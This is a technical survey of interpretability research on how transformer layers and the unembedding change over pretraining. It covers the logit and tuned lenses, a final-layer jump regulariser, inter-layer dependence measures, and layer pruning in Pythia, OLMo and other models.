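The logit lens roughly shows which token the model is about to predict, which the shape of a layer's states doesn't reveal. It does this by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state. Applying it to every layer of successive checkpoints should therefore show when each layer starts to favour the model's eventual answer. But training also changes the unembedding, so a layer can appear to have learned something when only the unembedding has changed.

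### A changing layer or a changing reader

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, set out the problem for the last layer. Let h be the normalised final state and w_v the row of the unembedding that belongs to token v. The token's logit is h · w_v, and between two checkpoints it changes by

```
Δ(h · w_v) = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v
```

The first term comes from the change in the state, the second from the change in the unembedding, and the third from the two changing together. Suppose the state is a single number that rises from 2 to 3 while the unembedding row rises from 0.5 to 1. The logit then rises by 2, from 1 to 3. The change in the state alone accounts for 0.5 of this increase, the change in the unembedding alone for 1, and their joint change for 0.5. The logits alone are not enough to recover this split.

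For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B's unembedding at step 1,000 scores "is" above the correct "are". The final checkpoint's unembedding, applied to the same hidden state, scores "are" higher.

The lens has the same weakness at intermediate layers, and the learned scale in the final normalisation also changes during training. Comparing layers within one checkpoint is safer, because the lens applies the same unembedding to every layer. If the lens's predictions improve at every layer between two checkpoints, the unembedding is a likely cause, whereas an improvement at one layer but not its neighbours is more likely to come from that layer.

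### The tuned lens

Even in a finished model, the logit lens can miss a prediction that a layer holds in a different coordinate system. The tuned lens, a fitted method, tries to correct this. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write it as

```
TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens( A_l h_l + b_l )
```

Training chooses a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer so that the resulting distribution comes as close as possible to the model's final one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution p and another distribution q, it is

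```
KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )
```

The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as q assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under p. If p assigns two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and q assigns them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is about 0.21 bits.

The two lenses can give very different dates for when a layer begins to carry the prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted lenses of this type to finished Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the fitted lens already ranked the token the model finally predicted first at about 20 per cent of positions after layer 1, while the logit lens did so at almost no positions until the last part of the stack.

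Some of those early hits may need very little context. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75 per cent of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80 per cent of these early predictions change by the last layer. The vector b_l can raise the scores of common tokens whatever the state contains, so a fitted lens can sometimes be right just because it favours a common token such as "the". However, Gupta and colleagues interpret the frequent tokens as the model's own statistical guesses, and cite ablations of the lens as evidence.

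They also tested the tuned lens causally. They took a hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it into a multiple-choice question with answers A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they inserted the state at an early layer, but answered with a sentiment label when they inserted it at a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranks all the valid options at the top, so for this task the lens's timing matches a change that affects the model's output.

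*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) concludes that the logit lens is too weak a probe and the tuned lens possibly too strong, which leaves "intermediate prediction" poorly defined. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that even when a reading is correct, later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token.

Researchers also have to fit a new tuned lens for every layer of every checkpoint. Each lens is trained to match that checkpoint's output and still uses that checkpoint's unembedding, so it can correct a mismatch between an intermediate layer and the last one, but not an undertrained unembedding.

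### How the unembedding develops

To follow the unembedding directly, He and colleagues adapted the crosscoder. They took every token's row at 32 checkpoints, centred and rescaled the rows of each checkpoint, and trained one dictionary of directions, called features, to rebuild them all:

```
row of token v at checkpoint t  ≈  b(t) + Σ_f a_vf(t) D_f(t)
```

D_f(t) is the direction of feature f at checkpoint t. The coefficient a_vf(t) is a fixed strength for token v and feature f, or zero at checkpoints where the feature contributes too little to pass a threshold. Because the strength is shared across the whole run, feature 12 at step 512 is the same feature as at step 143,000, although its direction and length may have changed. The length determines how far the feature can move the logits of its tokens. The method needs training but no text, so it is partly a weights-only method and partly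 a fitted one.

The dictionaries for Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and OLMo-2-7B account for 81 to 92 per cent of the variance in the rows. He and colleagues then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as changes in the features' lengths and directions, and combined them into a score that is high only when several coincide. To test whether a peak in the score could be accidental, they shifted the six curves in time independently, which preserves the shape of each curve but breaks any alignment between them.

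In all three Pythia models, the score peaks between about steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training). The peak stands out from the shifted curves (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). It falls in the same window for 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different settings. With simpler measures that use no dictionary, the largest movement comes slightly earlier, at the checkpoint pair that ends at step 256 or 512.

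In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaks between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak isn't statistically distinguishable from the shifted curves (p = 0.12). He and colleagues note that this window, 1 to 3 per cent of the way through training, is at a similar point to Pythia's. In tokens, however, Pythia's window runs from roughly 1 to 3 billion and OLMo-2's from roughly 38 to 118 billion. The evidence for a distinct reorganisation therefore comes only from Pythia, a single model family trained on one dataset in one order.

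As the rows change, they begin to encode broad word categories. He et al. trained simple classifiers on the rows of Pythia-160M to recognise 35 such categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 0.50 at the start, which is chance, to 0.87 at the end, and 33 of the categories made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. From step 512, the classifiers did better than ones that used only token frequency, length and similar properties.

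The learning-rate warm-up ends at step 1,430, within the Pythia window. The checkpoints can't show whether the two events coincide exactly, because the dictionary has only one checkpoint, step 1,000, between steps 512 and 2,000. To separate the possible causes, He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Three differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding, and the fourth had half the warm-up, 715 steps.

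| Change from baseline | Median step at which features peak |
|---|---|
| Unembedding learns at a quarter of the rate | 128 |
| None | 64 |
| Unembedding learns at four times the rate | 32 |
| Warm-up halved | 64 |

The unembedding's learning rate clearly affects the peak's timing. The warm-up result is less conclusive because, if the learning rate rises linearly, halving the warm-up only doubles the rate at these early steps. A fourfold change in the rate moved the peak by one checkpoint, so a twofold change might have moved it too little to detect. These peaks also come long before the window found in the larger models. He and colleagues ran each condition only once. The unembedding also holds about 42 per cent of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B.

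### States ahead of the unembedding

In the same paper, He and colleagues asked whether the final state contains information before the model's output reflects it. By step 512, a probe of Pythia-6.9B's final state could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. But the model's own unembedding still chose the right verb form only about half the time, at chance. A probe that saw only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance, so the model had computed something that such a probe couldn't get from the words alone.

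He and colleagues also applied the unembeddings of the other intermediate checkpoints to the same step-512 states, and even the best did no better than chance on subject number. A more mature unembedding was therefore not enough for subject number at that step, and the states probably had to change as well.

For next-token prediction in general, the unembedding does lag behind the hidden states early in training. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's own unembedding with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (units of natural logarithm) for hidden states from step 256, but by only 0.15 for those from step 512, so the gap had nearly closed by then. The small models also had a gap, which closed sooner when the unembedding learned faster, and the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats.

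Using the final unembedding to decode every checkpoint has its own problem. On a set of sentences like the one about the keys, it raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states from 0.800 to 0.925. When He and colleagues rotated it to match the step-1,000 unembedding as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566. A rotation preserves how the tokens are arranged relative to one another, so the gain had depended on the final matrix's particular orientation. Most of the gain came from a few directions. In the dictionary's reconstruction of the final unembedding, removing eight features lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487, while removing matched random features gave 0.931.

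These experiments all concern the last layer, but they also make the lens an unreliable way to date learning in the lower layers before about step 1,600 in Pythia. Probing for the same information and applying the lens with several unembeddings would show whether the hidden state or the unembedding had changed.

### Paths through training and through depth

KL divergence can also compare whole models. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, ran Pythia checkpoints on 10,000 texts from the Pile and recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to each text in a table, with one row per checkpoint and one column per text. They then subtracted the row and column averages and rescaled the table so that the squared distance between two rows approximates the KL divergence between the two models, in bits per byte of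 text. Each row is a point in a space, so a sequence of checkpoints forms a path, and models of different sizes can be placed in the same space.

For Pythia-410M, the outputs of checkpoints 1,000 steps apart diverge by 0.069 after step 10,000 and by 0.023 after step 100,000. For comparison, two runs from different random starts diverge by about 0.11, and the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models diverge by 1.7. So just after step 10,000, a thousand steps of training change the model's output more than half as much as a different random start does.

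Kishino and colleagues plotted the paths of five Pythia models with t-SNE, a technique that places similar points close together in two or three dimensions. In three dimensions, parts of the paths form spirals, with an estimated period of about 30,000 steps for the 410-million-parameter model and 12,000 to 15,000 for the four larger ones. A spiral would mean that the outputs partly return towards earlier ones while drifting in another direction. But t-SNE distorts distances, and Kishino and colleagues attribute some apparent jumps in their two-dimensional plots to this distortion. They found the circular pattern by applying principal component analysis to the t-SNE coordinates, and principal component analysis produces wave-like curves even for a random walk in many dimensions. They do not determine what causes the spirals.

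Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance the weights moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The squared distance between the output vectors grew much more slowly. Late in training, the weights can therefore keep moving while the predictions stay nearly the same, which is another reason why a layer can change without its function changing.

Kishino and colleagues used the logit lens to treat the network up to each layer as a separate model. They found that successive layers trace "thread-like" paths and that models of the same family show similar trends.

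| Model | Layers 1 to 2 | Layers 16 to 17 | Layers 31 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0 | 22 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

The values are in bits per byte. The 22 for Llama-3-8B is suspiciously high. A model that spread its probability evenly over the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of only 17 bits per token, and most tokens are several bytes long. If the approximation holds at such distances, at least one of the two layers gives the text far less probability than uniform guessing would. The lens's failure to decode the layer is a more likely explanation than an enormous change in the prediction. Kishino and colleagues also warn that lens readings from shallow layers are noisy. All the models in the table have finished training, so the threads don't show how these paths form during training.

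### A growing jump at the last layer

The lens depends on the direction of the residual stream, and in many models the last layer changes that direction far more than the layers before it. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measure the change at layer l by its displacement, where cos is the cosine similarity:

```
Ψ_l = 1 - (1 + cos(h_(l-1), h_l)) / 2
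```

Displacement is 0 if the layer leaves the direction unchanged, 0.5 if the new state is perpendicular to the old one, and 1 if it points the opposite way. The jump rate then adds up every increase in displacement from layer l to the last layer L:

```
ζ_l = 100 × Σ_(k = l to L) max(0, Ψ_k - Ψ_(k-1))
```

In a 30-layer model they trained, the displacements at layers 28, 29 and 30 are 0.0143, 0.0237 and 0.0758. The jump rate at the last layer is 100 × (0.0758 − 0.0237), or 5.21. Starting from layer 29 also counts the rise of 0.0094 between layers 28 and 29, which brings the rate to 6.15. Layer 29 turns the state by about 18 degrees and layer 30 by about 32.

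Shibata and colleagues found jumps at or near the end in Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Gemma-7B has its largest jump one layer before the last. In Pythia and OLMo, the jump rate at the last layer rises throughout pretraining:

| Share of training completed | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 6.06 | 4.94 |
| 40% | 2.79 | 2.23 | 7.84 | 6.40 |
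| 60% | 5.37 | 4.55 | 8.84 | 7.63 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 9.11 | 10.3 | 9.14 |
| 100% | 11.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

Each value comes from a single checkpoint, so unlike similarity to the final checkpoint, the values don't have to rise towards the end of training. Most of the jump in Pythia forms after the first 20 per cent of training. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that by that point, the writes of nearly all layers in the larger models were already similar to their final ones. The two results are compatible because their similarity measure, CKA, ignores the size of a write, while displacement depends on it. For example, if a write of length 2 at right angles to a stream of length 10 doubles in length, displacement rises from 0.010 to 0.036, but the CKA between the old and new writes is still 1. Conjecture found large attention norms in Pythia's final layers, which is consistent with writes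 growing in this way.

The number of updates seems to matter more than the amount of text. Shibata and colleagues trained two 170-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, one in 20,000 steps and the other in 200,000. The jump rate was 1.93 in the shorter run and 7.24 in the longer one. Fitting the same text into fewer steps required batches ten times larger, which also made the gradients less noisy. The token count therefore can't be the sole cause of the jump rate, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the difference came from the number of updates or the batch size.

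### Training without the jump

Shibata and colleagues suspected that a model with a large jump relies too much on its last layer and underuses the middle ones. To test this, they added a penalty on displacement, the jump-suppressing regulariser or JREG, to the usual prediction loss:

```
loss = prediction loss + λ Σ_l w_l Ψ_l      with  w = softmax(α · (1, 2, ..., L))
```

The main experiments use λ = 1. Every layer has the same weight when α = 0, but when α = 1 the last layer has about 63 per cent of the total weight and the one before it about 23 per cent. Penalising only the last layer did not work, because the jump moved to the layer before it.

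With α = 1, JREG removed the jump in Llama-style models of all three sizes, and the average score on nine benchmarks rose slightly.

| Model | Jump rate, baseline | Jump rate, JREG | Benchmark average, baseline | Benchmark average, JREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170M (12 layers) | 7.24 | 0.00 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 1B (16 layers) | 5.42 | 0.00 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| 3.4B (30 layers) | 5.21 | 0.00 | 60.2 | 60.8 |

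The gain in the first row comes from a favourable random seed. Over ten seeds, the smallest model gained 0.41 points on average (p = 0.034 in a one-sided test), but the baseline scored higher with three of them. More than half of the gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which scores vary by up to ten points between seeds. Scores did not improve on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. JREG also did better in a comparison using five seeds on a second corpus.

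After fine-tuning on instructions, the 3.4-billion-parameter JREG model scored 4.67 on average with GPT-4 as the judge, and the baseline scored 4.28. The difference held over five fine-tuning seeds, but all five started from the same two pretrained models, so they provide little evidence about whether another pretraining run would give the same result.

The penalty's effect on the middle layers depends on model size. In the largest model, displacement fell from 0.0758 to 0.0018 at the last layer and rose slightly in most of the earlier ones. At layer 14, for example, it rose from 0.0362 to 0.0397. In the smallest model, it rose in only four of the 12 layers. With α = 0, displacement in the smallest model fell in every layer, but the benchmark average still rose from 47.5 to 48.3 in the single run reported. Larger displacement in the middle layers can't explain that gain, so the penalty may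 help in some other way.

Shibata and colleagues also stopped the computation at each intermediate layer and predicted directly from there. The JREG models had a lower loss at every intermediate layer, which is an advantage for saving computation by stopping early. One would expect this, because the penalty keeps the later states pointing in similar directions, so the unembedding can decode them at earlier layers.

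### Output work or underused middle layers?

The main evidence that the last layers do specialised output work comes from the updates they make. Lombardo and colleagues found that these layers make large updates along few directions, which bring the winning token into line with the unembedding. Deeper models had more middle layers but about the same number of these final layers. This suggests that the final layers do a task of roughly fixed size, such as converting the state into a form that the unembedding can use. The JREG models show that a model can do this work without a sharp turn at the end and with no loss on the benchmarks.

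The evidence that middle layers are underused is weaker, because a small displacement doesn't necessarily mean a small contribution. In most current architectures, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so an update of a given size changes its direction less. Sun and colleagues also found that replacing Llama 2's middle layers with copies of the central one hurt performance more than skipping them, which would be surprising if those layers did almost nothing. Still, the residual stream did move more in the early and middle layers of the larger JREG models, so the jump may partly reflect work that those layers could have done.

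The growing jump also makes the logit lens harder to interpret. As the last layer turns the state further, the state just below it moves further from the direction that the unembedding reads. The logit lens could then show the prediction forming later in the stack as training goes on, even if the lower layer contains as much information as before. Fitting a tuned lens to the second-to-last layer at successive checkpoints would help to show whether the prediction really forms later. If the tuned lens's loss stayed close to the model's own while the jump grew, the last layer would mostly be converting a finished prediction. If the gap between the two losses widened, the last layer would have taken over part of the prediction.

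## Do layers come to depend on one another?

A layer depends on an earlier one if what it adds to the residual stream changes when the earlier layer's contribution is removed. Neither single-layer deletion nor CKA measures this directly. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measured this dependence at checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and Amber and found that it grows during pretraining. However, studies of finished models suggest that many layers depend little on one another.

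### What two layers compute only together

Kim and Lim use identity ablation, which removes a layer by letting the residual stream pass it unchanged. Two layers with writes g_1 and g_2 allow four different runs: with both layers, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. If F is the stream that comes out of each run, the connected component of the two layers is

```
U_12(h) = F_12(h) - F_1(h) - F_2(h) + h
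        = g_2(h + g_1(h)) - g_2(h)
```

The first line is an inclusion-exclusion formula. It takes the joint result, subtracts what each layer does alone, and adds the input back because the two subtractions removed it twice. The second line shows what remains, the change that the first layer's write causes in the second layer's write.

Suppose the stream is the single number h = 1, the first layer always writes 1, and the second writes 0.5h². With both layers, the stream rises to 2, the second layer writes 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the output is 4. Alone, the second layer would write only 0.5. The connected component is therefore

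```
4 - 2 - 1.5 + 1 = 1.5
```

which is also 2 − 0.5. Kim and Lim normalise the component by dividing its length by the length of the last layer's write when all the earlier layers in the set are present. Here that gives 1.5/2, or 0.75. The result isn't a share of the write and can exceed 1. If the second layer wrote 0.5 after the first but 1.5 without it, the component would be −1 and the normalised value 2.

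Even linear layers have a connected component. If the writes are A_1 h and A_2 h, then

```
U_12(h) = A_2(h + A_1 h) - A_2 h = A_2 A_1 h
```

For k linear layers, the component is A_k ... A_2 A_1 h, the path through every layer. Running any subset of the layers gives the sum of the paths that use only those layers, and inclusion-exclusion cancels every path that skips any of the k layers. Layers with random weights therefore have a component too, so Kim and Lim compare each trained model with an early checkpoint.

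### Three or more layers

With three layers, the formula also has to remove what each pair does:

```
U_123 = F_123 - (F_12 + F_13 + F_23) + (F_1 + F_2 + F_3) - h
```

For a set T of k layers, it becomes a sum over all subsets S, with alternating signs:

```
U_T(h) = Σ_(S ⊆ T)  (-1)^(|T| - |S|)  F_S(h)
```

Everything cancels except the last layer's writes. For three layers, this leaves layer 3's write when layers 1 and 2 have both run, minus its write when only layer 1 has run, minus its write when only layer 2 has run, plus its write when neither has run.

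Suppose h = 1, layers 1 and 2 each always write 1, and layer 3 writes 0.5h. Layer 3 receives 3, 2, 2 or 1 in the four cases, so the component is 1.5 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. Layer 3 depends on both earlier layers, but their effects add up, so no part of the result requires all three layers. If layer 3 instead writes 0.5h², the component is 4.5 − 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 1, because each earlier write has a larger effect when the other is present. The normalised value is 1/4.5, or about 0.22.

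An exact calculation takes 2^k runs, which is 64 at order 6, where Kim and Lim stop. They measure only sets of adjacent layers.

### Growth in seven models

The researchers ran text from WikiText-103 through each checkpoint, averaged the normalised component over tokens, and took the geometric mean over all sets of k adjacent layers. Each cell below compares the earliest checkpoint with the latest one measured.

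| Model | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 6 | Ratio at order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 | 47.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.66 | 0.06 → 1.38 | 23.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 1.23 | 60.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.11 → 0.48 | 0.02 → 0.81 | 52.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 64.4 |
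| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 16.5 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 | 14.1 |

The ratio of the later value to the earlier one is above 1 in all 35 combinations of model and order, and is lowest (1.62) for Pythia-1B at order 2. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratios stay close to 1 at every order until step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), then grow. In Pythia-410M, the strongest components gradually concentrate in a band of layers fairly early in the stack.

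The Pythia measurements stop at step 64,000 of 143,000, so the later values describe models less than halfway through training. The baselines also differ. Pythia's are untrained models, but OLMo's first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens and Amber's after about 3.5 billion, so the OLMo and Amber ratios may understate the growth. They probably understate it only slightly, because OLMo-1B's first value is close to that of the untrained Pythia-1B, and Amber's is close to that of the untrained Pythia-6.9B, which has the same depth and width as Amber. Both checkpoints also come at about step 1,000 or earlier, before growth began in Pythia-1.4B.

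### What else could raise the component

The normalisation accounts for the size of the last layer's write but not for the sizes of the earlier ones, as Kim and Lim acknowledge. To see why this matters, take k linear layers on a single-number stream, each of which writes a times its input. The normalised component is

```
a^k / ( a (1 + a)^(k-1) ) = ( a / (1 + a) )^(k-1)
```

If a rises from 0.5 to 2, the fraction in brackets doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. The component then doubles at order 2 but grows 32-fold at order 6, even though the only change is that every layer writes more. A large ratio at order 6 therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a new computation involving six layers.

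We can roughly judge the ratios in the table by comparing them with simple compounding, in which each additional layer multiplies the ratio by the same factor. Amber's order-2 ratio of 1.71 would then become 1.71⁵, or 14.6, at order 6, which is close to the measured value of 14.1. For the Pythia models, the same calculation gives between 11 and 20, but the measured ratios range from 24 to 64, so their higher orders grew more than simple compounding would predict.

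Any deletion creates unfamiliar inputs, and the last layer may respond to them erratically, which could explain part of the excess. At order 6, the formula combines the last layer's writes for 32 different inputs. Whatever these writes have in common cancels, but unrelated parts accumulate. If 3 per cent of each write's squared length were unrelated to the other writes, that alone would give a normalised value of √(0.03 × 32), or about 0.98, the value for Pythia-410M.

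*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice of ablation method changed which components seemed responsible for a behaviour. To test whether the growth depends on removing layers completely, one could repeat the measurement but replace what each ablated layer adds to the residual stream with its average.

A large connected component can also come from redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate a layer, later layers often compensate for the loss. At layer 23 of a 32-layer model, this compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream changes. A backup layer, which writes more when an earlier layer is missing, has a connected component with that layer, just as a layer that builds on the earlier write does. Kim and Lim report only the component's length, which can't distinguish the two cases. Comparing the component's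 direction with that of the missing write would help, because a backup layer should partly reproduce that write.

### Deleting the component

To test whether the component matters to the model's output, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream directly after the last layer in the set and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. In the two-layer case, subtracting the component leaves

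```
h + g_1(h) + g_2(h)
```

which is the result of running both layers in parallel on the same input. In the example with h = 1, the output falls from 4 to 2.5.

Deleting the component raised perplexity more than deleting the random vector in all 35 combinations. In Pythia-6.9B at order 3, deleting the component multiplied perplexity by 809, while deleting the random vector doubled it. The gap was much smaller in Amber at order 4, where the factors were 1.1 for the component and 1.04 for the random vector, and in OLMo-1B at order 5, where they were 3.9 and 3.6.

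The factors also vary erratically from one order to the next. For OLMo-1B, the factor is 218 at order 2 and 2.5 at order 3. For Pythia-6.9B, it rises from 6.6 to 809, falls to 63, then rises to 1,472. A few sets of layers may account for the largest values, so the agreement in sign across all 35 combinations is better evidence than the size of any one factor.

A random vector is also a weak control. It is spread over thousands of directions, most of which later layers may barely use, whereas the component comes from the layer's actual writes. The result shows that the component lies in directions that affect the output, but not that the joint part of a write matters more than the rest. Testing that would require subtracting an equally long piece of the layer's solitary write.

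A component's length may also be a poor guide to its effect on the prediction, because interactions can cancel. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports 1,440 measurements of the effect of removing several parts of a pretrained model together. The median total interaction was 0.30 logits. Interactions within single blocks added up to a median of 0.31 logits and interactions between layers to a median of 0.59, and the two often partly cancelled.

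### The second half of the Pythia run

In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) used another measure and included the checkpoints that Kim and Lim leave out. They approximated each layer's effect near a given input by its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the incoming state changes what the layer writes. They then tested whether the directions one layer responds to most strongly, and the directions it writes in as a result, match those of another layer. In Pythia-6.9B and 12B, this coupling was low before training and rose up to step 143,000, becoming strongest between neighbouring layers.

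The relationship between layers therefore continues to change after step 64,000, but coupled layers don't necessarily depend on one another. Suppose two linear layers have the same Jacobian, and each responds only to direction x and writes only in direction y, at right angles to x. Their coupling is perfect, but their connected component is zero because the second layer doesn't respond to anything the first one writes. Coupling shows that layers come to transform states in similar ways, which is compatible with both dependence and redundancy.

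Aubry and colleagues also found that models with higher coupling tend to score better on benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8 across more than 30 models. Similarity between layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean depth is wasted, although the correlation doesn't establish that coupling improves performance.

### Choosing layers to remove by similarity or dependence

To make a model smaller, researchers often remove layers whose states have a high CKA with those of their neighbours. Kim and Lim found that high CKA tends to go with a weak connected component. The rank correlation between the two across pairs of layers was negative in all seven models, but ranged from −0.66 in Pythia-1B to only −0.19 in Pythia-6.9B.

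They then removed blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers. For each model and block size, they compared the block with the weakest components to the block with the highest CKA. The resulting perplexities for blocks of two and four layers were:

| Model | Intact | Weakest component, 2 | Highest CKA, 2 | Weakest component, 4 | Highest CKA, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34.7 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 155.6 | 126.5 |
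| Pythia-1B | 30.4 | 233.1 | 76.3 | 130.8 | 130.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.1 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 137.4 | 96.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 22.0 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 50.8 | 47.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 35.8 | 32.4 | 39.7 | 38.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 49.3 | 88.9 | 173.8 | 183.4 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 23.8 | 55.7 | 40.7 | 49.9 |

Kim and Lim emphasise Amber, where CKA was unreliable. For all three block sizes, removing the block with the highest CKA did more damage than removing the one with the lowest, although similarity-based methods assume the opposite. Across all 21 comparisons, however, selecting a block by CKA did less damage in 14, selecting by connected component did less in six, and one was a tie. Nearly all the comparisons that favoured CKA were in Pythia. The component did better at two of three block sizes in both OLMo and Amber.

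Two layers that hardly interact can still matter to the model, because each can make a large contribution of its own. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 had the weakest interaction component of any pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. CKA had correctly ranked this pair as the riskiest to remove.

All these comparisons use perplexity on one collection of Wikipedia articles. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that early layers matter most when models are evaluated by likelihood, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating text. Removing a block could therefore have little effect on perplexity but still make the model worse at solving mathematics problems.

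### Replacement and interchange

Two layers can also be redundant in different senses. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests of redundancy. Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with another's, so one of the original layers no longer runs. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run but in the opposite order. For both tests, Garcia measures the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions. Replacement can be done in either direction, and Garcia uses the larger of the two divergences.

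Interchange has a simple relationship to the connected component. For two adjacent layers, write U_12 for the component in the original order and U_21 for the component in the reversed order. The outputs before and after the swap differ by

```
F_12(h) - F_21(h) = U_12(h) - U_21(h)
```

because the solitary writes are the same in both orders. In the example with h = 1, the original order gives 4 and the reversed order gives 2.5. The difference is the whole component of 1.5, since the layer that always writes 1 doesn't respond to the other.

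Garcia argues that if swapping two layers hardly matters, each must write nearly independently of the other, so removing the weaker one should be safe. This doesn't follow, because whichever layer comes first could change what the other writes by the same large amount. For example, if two linear layers each multiply a single-number stream by 3, the output is the same in either order, but the second layer writes three times as much as it would alone. Garcia describes the argument as supported by experiments but not formally guaranteed.

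Those experiments give different results for different models. When Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3-8B, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 10.2 per cent for layers chosen by interchange, 24.3 per cent for CKA and 48.1 per cent for replacement. Removing one random set of three layers raised it by 17.2 per cent, less than removing the sets chosen by CKA or replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing three layers raised perplexity by about the same amount whether they were chosen by interchange (40.3 per cent), by replacement (39.1 per cent) or at random (40.4 per cent). Both tests did better than chance when one layer or five were removed. Which method works best therefore depends on the model, and measuring the damage directly is still the safest check.

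Garcia also measured the gap between the two tests (replacement divergence minus interchange divergence) during Pythia's training. For neighbouring layers, the mean gap grew from 0.035 nats in the untrained Pythia-410M to 0.263 at step 143,000. In Pythia-1.4B, it grew from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. Replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour thus became more disruptive relative to swapping the two. This suggests that neighbouring layers develop different functions, and that having both layers matters more than their order.

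The gap varies widely between pairs. At the end of training, the median gap was only 0.067 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.148 in Pythia-410M, so a few pairs account for much of the higher mean in the larger model. In both models, the largest gap was next to the boundary of the stack.

Some growth in the gap is also unsurprising, because an untrained model's predictions are close to uniform and neither test can change them much. But for pairs up to three layers apart in Pythia-1.4B, the gap was still about zero at step 1,000, when the model had already learned something about token frequencies, and it reached 0.347 by the end of training. This late start is consistent with Kim and Lim's finding that connected components in the same model began to grow only after step 1,000, although Garcia has no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 16,000.

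### Weak dependence in the later layers of finished models

The clearest evidence against strong dependence comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it processed ten grade-school mathematics problems, and measured how much each later layer's write changed:

```
change = ||write with the layer - write without it|| / ||write with the layer||
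```

For the layer directly above the skipped one, this is the normalised order-2 component. Kim and Lim average it over tokens, while Csordás and colleagues take the largest value over all tokens and prompts to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. If the change were 0.05 for 99 tokens and 0.9 for one, the average would be about 0.06 and the maximum 0.9.

Even by this generous measure, layers in the second half had little influence on the layers above them, though they were as important for the prediction as earlier layers. When the researchers skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, it barely affected computations at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly makes separate adjustments to the prediction for the current token. In Qwen 3 32B, however, it was the early layers that seemed to work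 independently, and the model began combining information from earlier tokens only around layer 40.

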